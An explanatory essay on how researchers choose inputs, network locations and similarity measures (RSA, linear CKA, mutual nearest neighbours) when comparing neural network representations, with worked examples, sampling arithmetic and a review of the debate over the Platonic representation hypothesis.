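# Choosing which inputs and which parts of a neural network to examine when studying its internal representations

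## Representations, similarity scores and the sampling problem

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The intermediate numbers are the network's internal representations. Researchers study them to learn what the network has learned from its training data and how it arrives at its outputs. They feed the network some inputs, record the activity in some part of it, and look for structure in the recordings, such as a unit that is active for pictures of dogs or a grouping of words that matches the grouping in another network.

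No study of a neural network's internal representations covers every input and every part of the network. A language model accepts any text, and a large one has thousands of units in each of dozens of layers. A researcher records the network's responses to a few hundred or a few thousand inputs at a handful of places, and then usually wants to draw conclusions about the network in general. Whether that generalization is sound depends on which inputs and places the researcher chose. The difficulty is most visible when researchers compare two networks, since they must choose a place in each. The best-known dispute of this kind is over whether different AI models are converging on the same representations.

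### Layers, tokens and activation vectors

A network's layers run one after another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write a network with L layers as a chain of functions:

f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾

The first layer takes the input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. A layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number for a given input, its activation. The activations of one layer, in a fixed order, form an activation vector, which is the layer's representation of the input. If the layer has 4,096 units, the representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Distances and angles in this space work as they do on paper, and they are meaningful. For example, the vector for "dog" in a language model lies fairly close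 to the vectors for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each layer produces one vector per token rather than one per sentence. A vision transformer, the type of image model discussed most below, does the same with small patches of the image. It often has an extra position, the class token, which belongs to no patch and whose vector serves as a summary of the whole image. To get a single vector for a sentence at layer 12, a researcher has to choose one token's vector or pool the vectors of all the tokens, for instance by averaging them. The location of a representation, meaning the place where a researcher reads it, therefore includes the layer, the token position, the component within the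 layer and the units.

Once the researcher has chosen a location in the network, a study of N inputs produces a table of numbers with one row for each input and one column for each unit at that location. All of the researcher's conclusions about the network must come from this table.

### Why two models' numbers do not line up

Suppose the first unit of a layer in one language model has an activation of 0.8 for the word "dog", and the first unit of a layer in another has an activation of −2.1. We can't conclude anything from comparing these values, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary and the first unit of one model has no particular counterpart in the other. The layers may also differ in size, so some units may have no counterpart at all.

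Matching up the units would not be enough either, because two layers can hold the same arrangement of points turned at different angles. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that if a network's random starting weights favor no direction, then rotating its activations leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. Which way the cloud of points faces is then an accident of the run. (There are exceptions. As Klabunde and colleagues note, rotation does matter for word vectors whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".)

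Choosing a similarity score means deciding which differences between two layers to ignore. Raghu and colleagues had earlier proposed treating two representations as equivalent whenever an invertible linear map turns one into the other, even if the map stretches some directions far more than others, because the next layer could undo the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. First, they proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear map gives the same value to all representations that have at least as many units as there are inputs, so long as no input's vector is a weighted sum of the others. With 4,096 units and 1,000 sentences, such a score would carry no information about the models. Second, uneven stretching matters because networks with different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, and the distances between inputs depend mainly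 on those directions. They concluded that a score should be unaffected by rotation, the order of the units and overall scale, but should change when some directions are stretched more than others.

Researchers can get around the mismatch by comparing relationships between inputs. For each model, they make a table of how similar the model's representations of the inputs are to one another. Both tables have N rows and N columns, whatever the sizes of the layers, so researchers can compare them entry by entry. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the idea to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". The method also works across kinds of data if the inputs come in matched pairs. For example, if a language model receives the words "apple" and "orange" and a vision model receives pictures of the two fruits, a researcher can compare how similar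 the words are in the first model with how similar the pictures are in the second.

### Three similarity scores

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, illustrate it with a comparison of a monkey's brain and a human's, in which researchers had electrode readings from one, brain scans from the other, and the same pictures shown to both. The calculation takes the distance between every pair of inputs in system A, does the same in system B, and correlates the two lists:

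RSA = correlation of dᴬ(i, j) with dᴮ(i, j), over all pairs of inputs i < j

For N inputs there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 sentences give 499,500 distances per model. Which differences between models the score ignores depends on the distance d and on the type of correlation used to compare the two lists of distances. If d is ordinary (Euclidean) distance, rotating either model's vectors doesn't change the score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who introduced the method, instead used one minus the correlation between two activation vectors. This ignores overall scale but is sensitive to rotation, because the correlation subtracts each vector's average over its units, and rotation can change that average. A rank correlation between the lists, such as Spearman's, uses only the order of the distances, not their exact sizes.

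**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** is the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. Let X be the table of activations from one model and Y the table from the other, with one row per input in both, and subtract from each column its average. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units, since it adds up the squared products between every unit of one model and every unit of the other. A short piece of algebra shows that it equals something else: the sum of the products of matching entries in the two models' input-by-input similarity tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. The denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. Rotation, reflection, reordering of units, overall scale and a constant shift of all the vectors leave CKA unchanged. The sizes of the similarities do count, and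 they count for every pair of inputs, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other.

**The mutual k-nearest-neighbor score** discards much more. For each input i, find the k inputs nearest to it in model A and call that set Aᵢ; find the k nearest in model B and call that set Bᵢ. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

score = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

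The gallery is the set of inputs searched for neighbors. A score of 0 means that no input has a neighbor in common across the two models, and 1 means that every input has the same neighbors in both. The score depends only on which inputs are among the k nearest, so it is unaffected by rotation, overall scale, exact distances, the order of the k neighbors, or the arrangement of inputs farther away. Published scores may use a different definition, such as the Jaccard version, which divides the number of shared neighbors by the size of the two sets' union instead of by k. If two models share five of ten neighbors, the first formula gives 0.5 and the Jaccard version gives 0.33.

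### Five animal words in two models

This table gives invented vectors for five inputs (dog, cat, wolf, shark and jellyfish) in two hypothetical language models, each with a layer of two units. In this example, k is 2.

| Word | Vector in A | Vector in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (−3, 0) | (4, 2) | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 2/2 |
| cat | (−2, −1) | (6, −1) | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2/2 |
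| wolf | (−2, 2) | (−1, 4) | dog, cat | shark, dog | 1/2 |
| shark | (2, 2) | (−4, 1) | wolf, cat | wolf, jellyfish | 1/2 |
| jellyfish | (5, −3) | (−5, −6) | shark, cat | shark, wolf | 1/2 |

For the "wolf" row, the squared distance from "wolf" to "dog" in model A is (−2 + 3)² + (2 − 0)² = 5. The same sum gives 9 for "cat", 16 for "shark" and 74 for "jellyfish", so the two nearest neighbors are "dog" and "cat". In model B the squared distances are 18 to "shark", 29 to "dog", 74 to "cat" and 116 to "jellyfish", so the two nearest are "shark" and "dog". The models share one of their two neighbors. The average of the last column is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.7.

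That score is less impressive than it sounds, because chance alone would give about 0.5. Each word has only four possible neighbors, and two random pairs drawn from those four would share one member on average.

On the same ten vectors, the other two scores are 0.78 for RSA with ordinary distances and a rank correlation, and 0.90 for linear CKA. The scores differ because the models agree well on the broad layout, with the pets at one end and the jellyfish at the other, but less well on which inputs are closest to each other. CKA mostly reflects the broad layout. A reader who saw only the 0.90 would get a rather different impression of how similar the models are from one who saw only the 0.7.

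If we replace the shark with a hamster, at (−3, −3) in model A and (8, −2) in model B, and leave the other words where they are, the neighbor score rises to 0.8. Neither model has changed. In model B, the wolf's nearest neighbor had been the shark instead of the cat, and the new sample no longer contains the word that exposed this disagreement.

### What a score depends on

Written out in full, then, a similarity score is a function of more than two models:

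score = m(A at location a, B at location b, on input sample X)

Here m is the measure. Changing any of these can change the score. "Models A and B have a similarity of 0.7" is therefore incomplete, like "the two cities are 300 apart". Muttenthaler and colleagues arrive at a similar list after reviewing work in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They find that in most studies the researcher controls five things: the data, the systems, the measurements taken from each system, any further processing that turns those measurements into an "embedding", and the function that turns the result into a score.

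Their extreme example of the last choice involves two systems that hold the same two signals. In the first, 99% of the neurons carry signal A and 1% carry signal B; in the second, the proportions are reversed. A measure that fits a linear regression from one system to the other would score them as identical, because the same information is available in both. RSA would score them as very dissimilar, because most of the activity carries signal A in one system and signal B in the other. Neither result is a mistake. The authors advise using several measures where possible and seeing which conclusions hold across them.

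That advice helps with choosing a similarity measure. It helps less with choosing inputs and locations in the network, which are the main concern of the objection that Quanta Magazine reported in January 2026. Nobody can inspect a language model's representation of every conceivable sentence, or a vision model's representation of every image, so researchers have to decide which inputs are representative, where in the network to look, and how to compare representations across very different models. The last question has a technical literature that includes theorems. The first two don't have answers of that kind, because no formula can determine which sentences matter. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the selection of data and stimuli among the field's open problems, and the researchers Quanta interviewed, including Phillip Isola, Alexei Efros and Christopher Wolfram, disagree about how worrying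 the problem is.

Klabunde and colleagues caution that high similarity between models' outputs on one set of inputs may only show that the inputs were easy. Inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences that familiar ones hide. The same problem applies to representations, which are harder to compare than outputs, and there it is also uncertain which parts of the networks to compare.

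### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its first test

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a paper from MIT, made these questions prominent. It proposed that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name alludes to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects outside. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the world that produces them is outside the cave.

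They offered several reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations will do for all of them. Larger models are more likely to reach the best available solution, if there is one. And deep networks have a bias toward simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. They also worked through an idealized case. Picture a world made of discrete events, each of which an image or a text records without loss, and a learner whose training consists of telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. For such a learner, the similarity between two vectors comes to equal, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

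log [ P(a given b) / P(a) ]

The pointwise mutual information of a and b is the logarithm of how much more often a occurs near b than it occurs overall. Since images and texts record the same events, these values are the same for both, so a vision learner and a language learner end up with the same table of similarities.

The derivation requires that no information is lost between an event and its record. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions don't meet this requirement, since it is hard to describe a total solar eclipse fully in words, or to draw the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". The argument also concerns the complete statistics of a world, and they likewise define a representation as a function that assigns a vector to every possible input. An experiment can record only the function's values on the inputs tested.

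For their main experiment, those inputs were 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with their captions, from the WIT collection. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then computed the mutual k-nearest-neighbor score with k = 10. A picture and its caption count as the same input. To compute the score, they took each picture's ten nearest pictures, found the share whose captions were also among the ten nearest to that picture's caption, and averaged this share over all the pictures.

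The paper uses the class token at every layer of the vision models and the average of all the caption's token vectors at every layer of the language models. It computes the score for every pairing of a language layer with a vision layer and keeps the highest, because the researchers did not know in advance where any alignment would appear. A 32-layer language model and a 24-layer vision model, for example, give 768 scores. The candidates also include a version that joins features together. Before measuring distances, the researchers cut off activations above the 95th percentile, because transformers tend to produce a few extreme values, and scaled every vector to the same length.

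At least one of these choices mattered a good deal. Using the vector of the caption's last token instead of the average produced no strong alignment. Putting the caption into a prompt and then using the last token gave trends similar to averaging, with slightly lower scores.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, in a range of sizes. The vision models were transformers trained by classifying images into labeled categories, reconstructing hidden parts of images (MAE), learning from unlabeled images (DINOv2), or matching images to text (CLIP). The paper's description of this experiment names the families but doesn't give the total number of models. Its figure of 78 vision models, 17 of them vision transformers, comes from a separate comparison among vision models. Quanta Magazine later reported five vision models and 11 language models, while *What Converges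 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reuses the 1,024 pairs, compares 12 language models with 17 vision transformers. The paper's list of families is therefore a better starting point for repeating the original experiment than these later counts.

The paper measures a language model's ability by how well it predicts four million tokens of text from a collection of web pages. The score is one minus the number of bits the model needs per byte of text, so higher is better. Alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score. The Bau Lab points out in its course notes on the paper that, in the plot for DINOv2, the smallest BLOOM model, with 0.56 billion parameters, was the weakest at language and the least aligned, while the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was highest on both measures. CLIP models had higher alignment scores than the other vision models, as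 one would expect of models trained with captions, and their scores fell after further training on image classification alone.

The separate comparison among the 78 vision models supported the same conclusion. It used 1,000 photographs of places and again k = 10, and the models that did well on more of 19 visual tasks were also more alike. The comparison across images and text is stronger evidence. Two vision models might agree because they learned the same quirks from similar training pictures, but that explanation is much less plausible when one model was trained only on pictures and the other only on text.

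The highest alignment score in the main plot was 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors. Random neighbor lists in a gallery of this size would share about 0.1 neighbors, so the alignment was well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or consists of "major differences left to explain".

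The choice of measure also shaped the result. The first attempts used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. The paper argues that CKA is too strict for this purpose, since it may not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. It also tests a hybrid that restricts CKA to the k nearest neighbors, with k ranging from a small number up to the whole set of 1,024. The trend was clearer when k was smaller. That is a reasonable case for looking at neighborhoods, but it narrows the claim. In this experiment, agreement about which inputs are close together rises with ability, but there is little evidence either way about the overall layout.

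The choice of inputs also affected the alignment score. A smaller test used images with long, dense descriptions, which a language model summarized at various lengths. The more detailed the caption, the better the text representations aligned with those of the images. The score therefore depends partly on how fully the captions describe the images, which is a property of the dataset and not of either model.

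The evidence above is as of 2024, and later work has revised it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend weakens considerably in a larger gallery, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that the trend persists for newer models when the captions are clean and informative enough.

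## Deciding which inputs the claim is about

The objection that Quanta Magazine reported conflates two difficulties, the number of possible inputs and the choice among them. Deciding which inputs matter is much harder than dealing with their number, which is a minor problem. Pollsters estimate the opinions of a hundred million voters from about a thousand interviews, and the same arithmetic works for a network's inputs.

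### How many inputs an average needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a certain unit in a language model is active. Each input gets a 1 if the unit is active and a 0 if it isn't, and the researcher wants the average over some population of inputs. Any other property will do, as long as it belongs to a single input and lies between 0 and 1. The researcher draws n inputs independently from the population and averages their values. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that this sample average misses the population average by ε or more:

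P(|sample average − population average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To get within 0.05 at 95% confidence, set ε to 0.05 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05:

2 exp(−0.005n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 738

About 740 draws are enough for a margin of 0.05. The formula doesn't include the population size, so the answer is the same for a hundred thousand sentences as for infinitely many. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and averaging n independent draws divides that by √n, which keeps the error small. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes four times as many draws, about 2,950. The bound is cautious, and the approximation that pollsters use gives only about 385 draws for a margin of 0.05.

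The draws have to be independent. Taking 740 sentences from ten Wikipedia articles gives far fewer than 740 independent draws from Wikipedia, because sentences in the same article share a subject and a style. The property also has to belong to each input on its own. This rules out applying the reasoning directly to similarity scores, because an input's nearest neighbors depend on what else is in the sample.

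### No neutral way to draw a sentence

Hoeffding's inequality requires a probability distribution over inputs. No distribution can give every possible sentence the same probability, because sentences can have any length and so there are infinitely many of them. Equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, when they have to add up to 1. Any distribution must therefore favor some sentences heavily over others. Some finite list of sentences will always account for at least 99% of the total probability, so choosing a distribution largely means choosing which sentences are on that list.

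Real networks usually take inputs of limited size. This makes the set of inputs finite, so a uniform distribution over it exists, but it is of little use. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, is one of 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possibilities, a number with over 362,000 digits. Drawing uniformly from this set means picking every color value at random, which virtually always produces colored static, even though the set contains every photograph of that size. In a photograph, neighboring pixels mostly have similar values, while in a uniform draw, a value comes within 10 levels of its neighbor's only about 8% of the time.

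Text has the same problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, 99.998% of the possible texts are exactly 1,000 tokens long, and a typical one is a string of unrelated word fragments. Drawing 740 of these texts at random is enough to estimate a network's average behavior on them precisely, but the estimate will describe how the network responds to noise.

A sample can only be representative of a particular target population, which is the set of inputs that a claim covers, together with their relative frequencies. For a question about what a network learned in training, the natural population is the training data. For a prediction of how the network will behave after deployment, it is deployment traffic, meaning the inputs that users send. Outside researchers often have access to neither. Other claims concern a single task, such as answering medical questions, or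 a domain, such as Python code.

How often each kind of input appears in the population matters as much as which kinds are included. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of inputs that contain code and 10% of inputs that are ordinary prose. It will be active on 26% of all inputs if one-fifth of them contain code and the rest are prose, but on 74% if four-fifths contain code. Two teams could therefore publish different figures for the same unit in the same network and both be correct.

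### Sampling situations as well as people

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1940s. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, objected to a double standard in his field. Experimenters worried about whether the people they tested were typical, then generalized freely from whatever pictures or tasks they had put in front of those people. His remedy, "representative design", was to sample the situations too, ideally by drawing them at random from a defined population. (Even the standard for people was partly an ideal. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, note that psychologists rarely draw participants at random and tend to rely on a narrow group, such as students.)

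Brunswik also faced a version of the problem of the missing uniform distribution. He wanted to study how well people judge the sizes of objects, but physical sizes in general have no finite range to sample from, since one can measure any object, any part of an object or any gap between objects. He made the population one he could sample by limiting it to the sizes that a particular person pays attention to in particular surroundings. Those sizes have a definite central tendency, and their logarithms seem to follow something like a normal distribution.

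Dhami and colleagues describe the study he ran on this principle in 1944. An experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, stopped her at random intervals, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured it. The study covered 180 situations. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to pick logged requests at random times of day, which is much less work for anyone who has the logs.

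Another of Brunswik's examples separates two easily confused sources of error, the sample of judges and the sample of people they judge. He had 25 judges rate photographs of 46 people and measured how closely their ratings of intelligence followed their ratings of another trait. The standard error of the correlation was 0.09 when he treated the people in the photographs as the sample and 0.04 when he treated the judges as the sample. (The correlations themselves differ slightly, because one uses the judges' averaged ratings and the other averages over individual judges.) Adding more judges would not have reduced the uncertainty from having only 46 faces. He suspected that this pattern was common, since individuals are probably more alike than situations are.

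Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Adding a 79th model would give a little more evidence about vision models in general, but none about how any of them represent faces or X-rays.

Representative samples also have a weakness, because they preserve the correlations found in nature. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that an object's shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so two systems can look alike even if one relies on shape and the other on texture. They recommend adding controlled stimuli that separate such features. Brunswik was suspicious of artificial combinations, and compared an experiment that uses untypical stimuli to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". A natural sample shows how similar two networks are on the inputs they will encounter, but an artificial one can still help explain why.

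### Averages, exceptions and examples

Even after a researcher has named the population, the form of the claim affects what a sample can establish. Some claims are about an average, such as that two models share 1.6 of ten neighbors on Wikipedia pictures and captions. Others are about every input, such as that a unit is active whenever a text mentions a dog. Still others are only that certain inputs exist, such as pictures for which two models have no neighbors in common. These forms are easy to confuse. "This unit detects dogs" could mean that the unit is active for most texts that mention dogs or for all of them, and the two claims need very different evidence.

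For an average, a random sample gives an answer with a known margin of error. A claim about every input is much harder to support, because a single exception refutes it and no number of confirmations proves it. If exceptions occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 draws, this chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

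A researcher who tests 1,000 inputs and finds no exceptions can conclude, at 95% confidence, that the exception rate is below about 0.3%. This limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of inputs tested. In a service that handles a million requests a day, there could still be about 3,000 exceptions a day.

| Independent draws | Margin of error for an average | Exception rate still possible if none appeared |
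|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0003% |

(Both columns are at 95% confidence, and the margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality.)

Sampling can't establish that a claim has no exceptions. To do that, a researcher can use a mathematical argument from the network's weights or, if there are few enough inputs, test every one the claim covers. For example, there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a researcher can check a claim about how a model represents their sums on every pair.

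An existence claim needs only one example, and the researcher can find it by any method. Deliberate search is usually much faster than random sampling, but an example found this way doesn't show how common such cases are. Two models may disagree sharply about one picture found in a search of ten million, and hardly ever about others. If the search finds nothing, concluding that no example exists means making a claim about every input, which is harder to support.

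### Whether to look for agreement or difference

Phillip Isola, senior author on the Platonic representation hypothesis paper, accepts that no single paper can settle which inputs to use. To him, cases where models converge are more compelling than cases where they may not. "The endeavor of science is to find the universals," he told Quanta Magazine, and he thinks differences between models explain less than their similarities.

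Two models can disagree for many uninteresting reasons, including a poor caption or an unlucky choice of layer, but agreement well above chance between a model trained on pictures and one trained on text needs an explanation. Isola's preference for the cases that converge therefore seems reasonable as a way to support the claim that convergence happens somewhere. It doesn't help estimate how widespread convergence is, because giving those cases more weight leads to an overestimate.

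A study of vision models gives his side some further support. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke down the similarities that 162 models assign to objects into a small set of dimensions, then estimated how often each dimension recurred across models. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret than the model-specific ones and depended more on conceptual properties of the images. Models with more of them also better predicted human similarity judgments and activity in a macaque brain area that handles object recognition. The shared dimensions therefore do seem more meaningful. But neither the size nor the performance of the models explained why some dimensions recurred, which fits poorly with the idea that models converge because they are becoming more capable.

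Alexei Efros, a Berkeley researcher who has advised three of the hypothesis's four authors, thinks they are wrong and that the differences between models are more revealing than the similarities. He pointed out that the pictures and captions in the Wikipedia dataset contain very similar information by design, while most of what we encounter has features that are hard to translate, which is why people go to an art museum instead of just reading the catalog. His criticism is about the target population. Captioned pictures represent the part of the visual world that someone has already put into words, and agreement between vision and language models ought to be easiest to find there.

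How much we learn from a difference depends partly on what we expected. Isola's argument works best if disagreement is normal and agreement is surprising. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, instead treats convergence as the default and asks where representations diverge. On that view, another case of agreement adds little, and the differences need explaining. Efros's research strategy therefore becomes more attractive as evidence for convergence accumulates, even if his doubts about the hypothesis become less convincing.

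Christopher Wolfram, who has studied representational similarity in language models at the University of Chicago, argued more narrowly that a result from one dataset doesn't show how the result generalizes, and that nobody knows what "some weirder dataset" would do to it. This leaves open whether convergence is real. It is the easiest of the three positions to act on, because researchers can measure similarity on more datasets, and those who have done so find that the scores change.

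### Whether "reality" can be the target population

The hypothesis is that models converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, accepts the evidence of convergence but rejects this description of it. Similarity scores compare relations between inputs, and the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derived is a statistic of how often observations occur together. The mathematics does not require an ideal object behind the observations. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper proposes instead that human practice, under physical constraints, ties images and words together, and that the geometry models share is a snapshot of that practice.

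How strongly two words are associated depends on the distribution of text. Suppose the word "bank" appears in 1 of every 1,000 passages in a collection of travel writing, but in 1 of every 100 passages that mention a river. The pointwise mutual information of the two words is log(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3. In a collection of financial news, "bank" might appear in 1 of every 100 passages whether or not they mention a river, which makes the value zero. The idealized learner in the derivation would place the words close together after training on the travel writing but represent them as unrelated after training on the financial news, and both results would be correct for the text it was trained on.

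Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make a related criticism by separating five claims that they think the original paper conflates: that models share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They accept the first, reject the last and take no position on the rest. A similarity score bears directly on whether models share a structure, and a comparison of weaker and stronger models bears on whether the shared part is growing. Claims about accuracy need other evidence. Huh and colleagues offer some. They found that language models whose representations were closer to those of the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

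Ramidi and Scharp offer dragons as a counterexample to the last claim. The English word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and the same is true of the Portuguese words and of pictures of these creatures. All three sets share a structure even though dragons don't exist.

Huh and colleagues had already allowed, in a footnote, that an "event" in their idealized world may be only an index for observations, in which case the joint distribution of those indices is itself the Platonic reality. Drawings of dragons and stories about dragons exist and occur together, so they can count as events. This handles the dragon example, but it makes "reality" mean roughly the distribution of what people record, which is close to what the critics were saying.

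A stronger reply came in October 2026 from Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns by giving similar vectors to two views of the same thing, while a further term in its objective stops all the vectors from becoming identical. The proof assumes a world with finitely many states z, each with a fixed probability. Each kind of data, such as images or text, records the states through its own function g, which never gives two states the same record. Training uses pairs of records, and the pairs correspond to the same pairs of states with the same frequencies in every kind of data. If the best solution is unique up to rotation, every separately trained encoder f then satisfies

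f(g(z)) = Q h(z)

where h is a single embedding of the world's states, common to all kinds of data, and Q is a rotation that may differ between encoders. The proof is short. Recording a state as an image or as a text only relabels it, so all the encoders are solving the same problem in different notation. The shared embedding is thus no peculiarity of text or of images, and the authors conclude that such a model learns a representation that "belongs to the world".

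This answers the suspicion that the scores reflect only habits of captioning. The result still depends on a choice of distribution, because the probabilities of the states and of the pairs are part of the problem that the encoders solve. In the version that Balestriero and LeCun solve explicitly, h consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from those probabilities, so different probabilities generally give a different h.

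Their experiments suggest that the choice of pairs matters a great deal. They trained one text model on pairs of descriptions of the same scene, and another to predict the next token in the same texts. The model trained on paired descriptions needed 21.6 million samples to align with DINOv2 about as well as the other did after 900 million.

None of this rules out a more modest reading of the hypothesis. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) state it as the claim that models may converge on a shared statistical model of the structure that generates their observations. They add that alignment can't establish what a given activation represents. A state that responds to dogs also responds to the patterns of light that dogs reflect, and perhaps to a horse in bad light. Two models could respond alike to all of these, and we still wouldn't know which one the state represents.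 In their view, the answer depends partly on how the rest of the network uses the state.

Similarity scores don't measure whether one model can use another's representations, but an experiment from November 2026 comes closer to doing so. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is", replaced its internal state at "Germany" with another model's state at "France", and checked whether the answer changed to "Paris". They first rotated the other model's state and rescaled it by a single factor. Across 12 language models from eight families, these transfers had a median accuracy of 41%, against 55% when the replacement came from the model's own state at "France". Models can evidently use one another's representations, but the prompts all tested factual recall, so the result may not hold for a poem or a page of code.

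## Drawing inputs from several sources

A similarity score computed on captioned Wikipedia pictures shows only how two models compare on inputs of that kind. To support a broader claim, a researcher can draw inputs from several sources and see how much the score changes across them.

The researcher divides the target population into strata, meaning kinds of input on which the result might differ, and draws a random sample from each. For a language model in an office assistant, the strata might be English prose, computer code and text in other languages. The samples should be the same size, because some scores depend on the number of inputs in the gallery. The researcher computes the score for each stratum and reports all the scores, along with their mean and spread.

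Suppose two models have mutual k-nearest-neighbor scores of 0.40 on English prose, 0.20 on code and 0.10 on other languages. The mean is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If prose makes up half of the assistant's requests, code 30% and other languages 20%, the weighted mean is 0.28. Both means are fair summaries, but a reader can't tell from them that the models share four times as many neighbors on prose as on other languages.

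It may seem simpler to mix all the inputs into one large sample and compute a single score. This can go badly wrong, because the score then also reflects the differences between sources. Suppose half of the inputs are X-rays and half are vacation photos. Two models both separate the X-rays from the photos, but their arrangements of the images within each kind are unrelated. In each model, the separation accounts for half of the total variance, and the rest is spread evenly over ten directions, with 5% in each. For a large sample, linear CKA is then about

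0.5² / (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²) = 0.25 / 0.275 ≈ 0.91

The scores for X-rays and for photos would both be close to zero if computed separately. The mutual k-nearest-neighbor score is much less vulnerable to this problem because an input's nearest neighbors mostly come from its own source.

### Sixty-four vision models on 23 datasets

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured how much similarity scores change between datasets. Their 64 vision models comprised 30 supervised models, which learn to classify labeled images, 20 self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and 14 image-text models, which learn to match images with text. The 23 datasets fell into four categories:

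| Category | Datasets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images, many domains | 10 | ImageNet, CIFAR-10 |
| Natural images, one domain | 6 | flowers, pets, aircraft |
| Specialized images | 4 | medical scans, satellite images |
| Structured images | 3 | textures, facial expressions |

For each dataset, they computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of the 64 models, using at most 10,000 images. To compare two datasets, they correlated the scores from one with the scores from the other. Over all pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

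They also drew 500 samples of 10,000 ImageNet images and recomputed the scores for six of the models. Linear CKA was stable across these samples, so the variation between datasets is unlikely to come from the particular images drawn.

A correlation of 0.756 means that the ordering of model pairs largely persists from one dataset to another. It doesn't mean that the scores themselves do. Correlation ignores any shift or rescaling that affects all the scores alike, as in this invented example:

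| Pair of models | CKA on dataset 1 | CKA on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C and D | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the two columns is exactly 1, and the order of the pairs is the same in both. But the score for A and B falls from 0.80 to 0.50, so with a similarity threshold of, say, 0.55, they would count as similar on the first dataset but not on the second. "A is more like B than like C" is therefore a safer claim to generalize than "A and B have a similarity of 0.80".

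Even the ranking of model pairs often changes between datasets. If the scores on two datasets followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.756, two model pairs picked at random would swap order about 23% of the time. Scores for pairs with middling averages varied more between datasets than scores for pairs with very high or very low averages.

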